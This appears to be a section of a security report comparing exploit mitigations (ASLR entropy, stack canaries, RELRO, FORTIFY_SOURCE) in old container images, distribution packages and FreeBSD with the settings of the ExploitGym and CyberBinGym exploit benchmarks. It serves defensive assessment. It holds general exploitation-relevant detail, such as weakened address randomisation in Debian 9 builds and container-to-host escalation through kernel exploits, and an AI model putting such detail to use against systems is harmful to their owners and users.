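Suppose a company built a container image from Debian 9 in 2018 and still runs it on an Ubuntu 26.04 server that updates itself every night. The server's kernel gets its fixes, and its ASLR setting is at the maximum. But the program in the container keeps the C library and the flaws it had in 2018 until somebody rebuilds the image from a newer base. The 2 MB alignment set by Debian 9's linker also reduces the random bits in the main program's address from 32 to 23. A check of the host's packages would not find these problems.

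Because containers share the host's kernel, an attacker who takes over a program in one container and then exploits the kernel controls the host and every other container on it. The compiler options used to build the image's programs don't protect against the kernel exploit.

### How much software has current defaults

Most files from an operating system's maker have its default protections, as Yu and colleagues found for Debian's packages and Becker and colleagues for Microsoft's own files in Windows 11. These studies cover only what the maker compiled, not commercial software, programs compiled by hand or the contents of containers, so they can't show how many machines run at least one weaker program. But they do show that ordinary servers and desktops aren't mostly unprotected. A machine that runs only its distribution's packages, as many do, has nearly all the protections its distribution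 lists.

Automatic updates help mainly by removing flaws. An exploit for a fixed flaw fails on an updated machine whatever protections the machine has, so updates reduce the number of exposed machines much faster than hardening does. Updates usually don't change a program's protections, because distributions tend to wait for a new release to change compiler options. Kernel updates are an exception, as they have both added and removed random bits in memory addresses.

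Servers also fall behind on updates because a failed update can leave a machine unreachable with nobody nearby to fix it. According to Help Net Security's *Germany puts €464,160 into fixing FreeBSD's Secure Boot and supply-chain gaps* (2026), Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is paying for tools that would let FreeBSD operators update the base system as packages and return automatically to a working version if a change fails. The contract is also meant to get security rebuilds of third-party packages to users sooner.

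### Which test setting each group resembles

Few programs on a normal Linux machine match ExploitGym's baseline exactly, because the kernel randomizes library addresses even for a badly compiled program.

| Group | Closest ExploitGym setting | Main difference from that setting |
|---|---|---|
| Program compiled with the standard GCC release | Baseline | Library addresses are random |
| FreeBSD 14.4 kernel, in functions without a canary | Baseline | Different kernel code and interfaces |
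| Program compiled by hand on Debian | Between the two | Random addresses, but no canaries |
| Ubuntu 16.04 package | Between the two | Canaries, but a fixed main program |
| 32-bit program from a current Ubuntu package | Between the two | Canaries, but few possible library addresses |
| FreeBSD base program, 64-bit | Protected | Partial RELRO |
| Official package or hand-built program on Ubuntu 26.04 | Protected | RELRO and FORTIFY_SOURCE are on |

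Commercial programs and container images can fall anywhere in the table, depending on who compiled them and when. CyberBinGym's rebuilt programs resemble current distribution packages, and its one baseline program with a published record resembles a hand-built Debian program.
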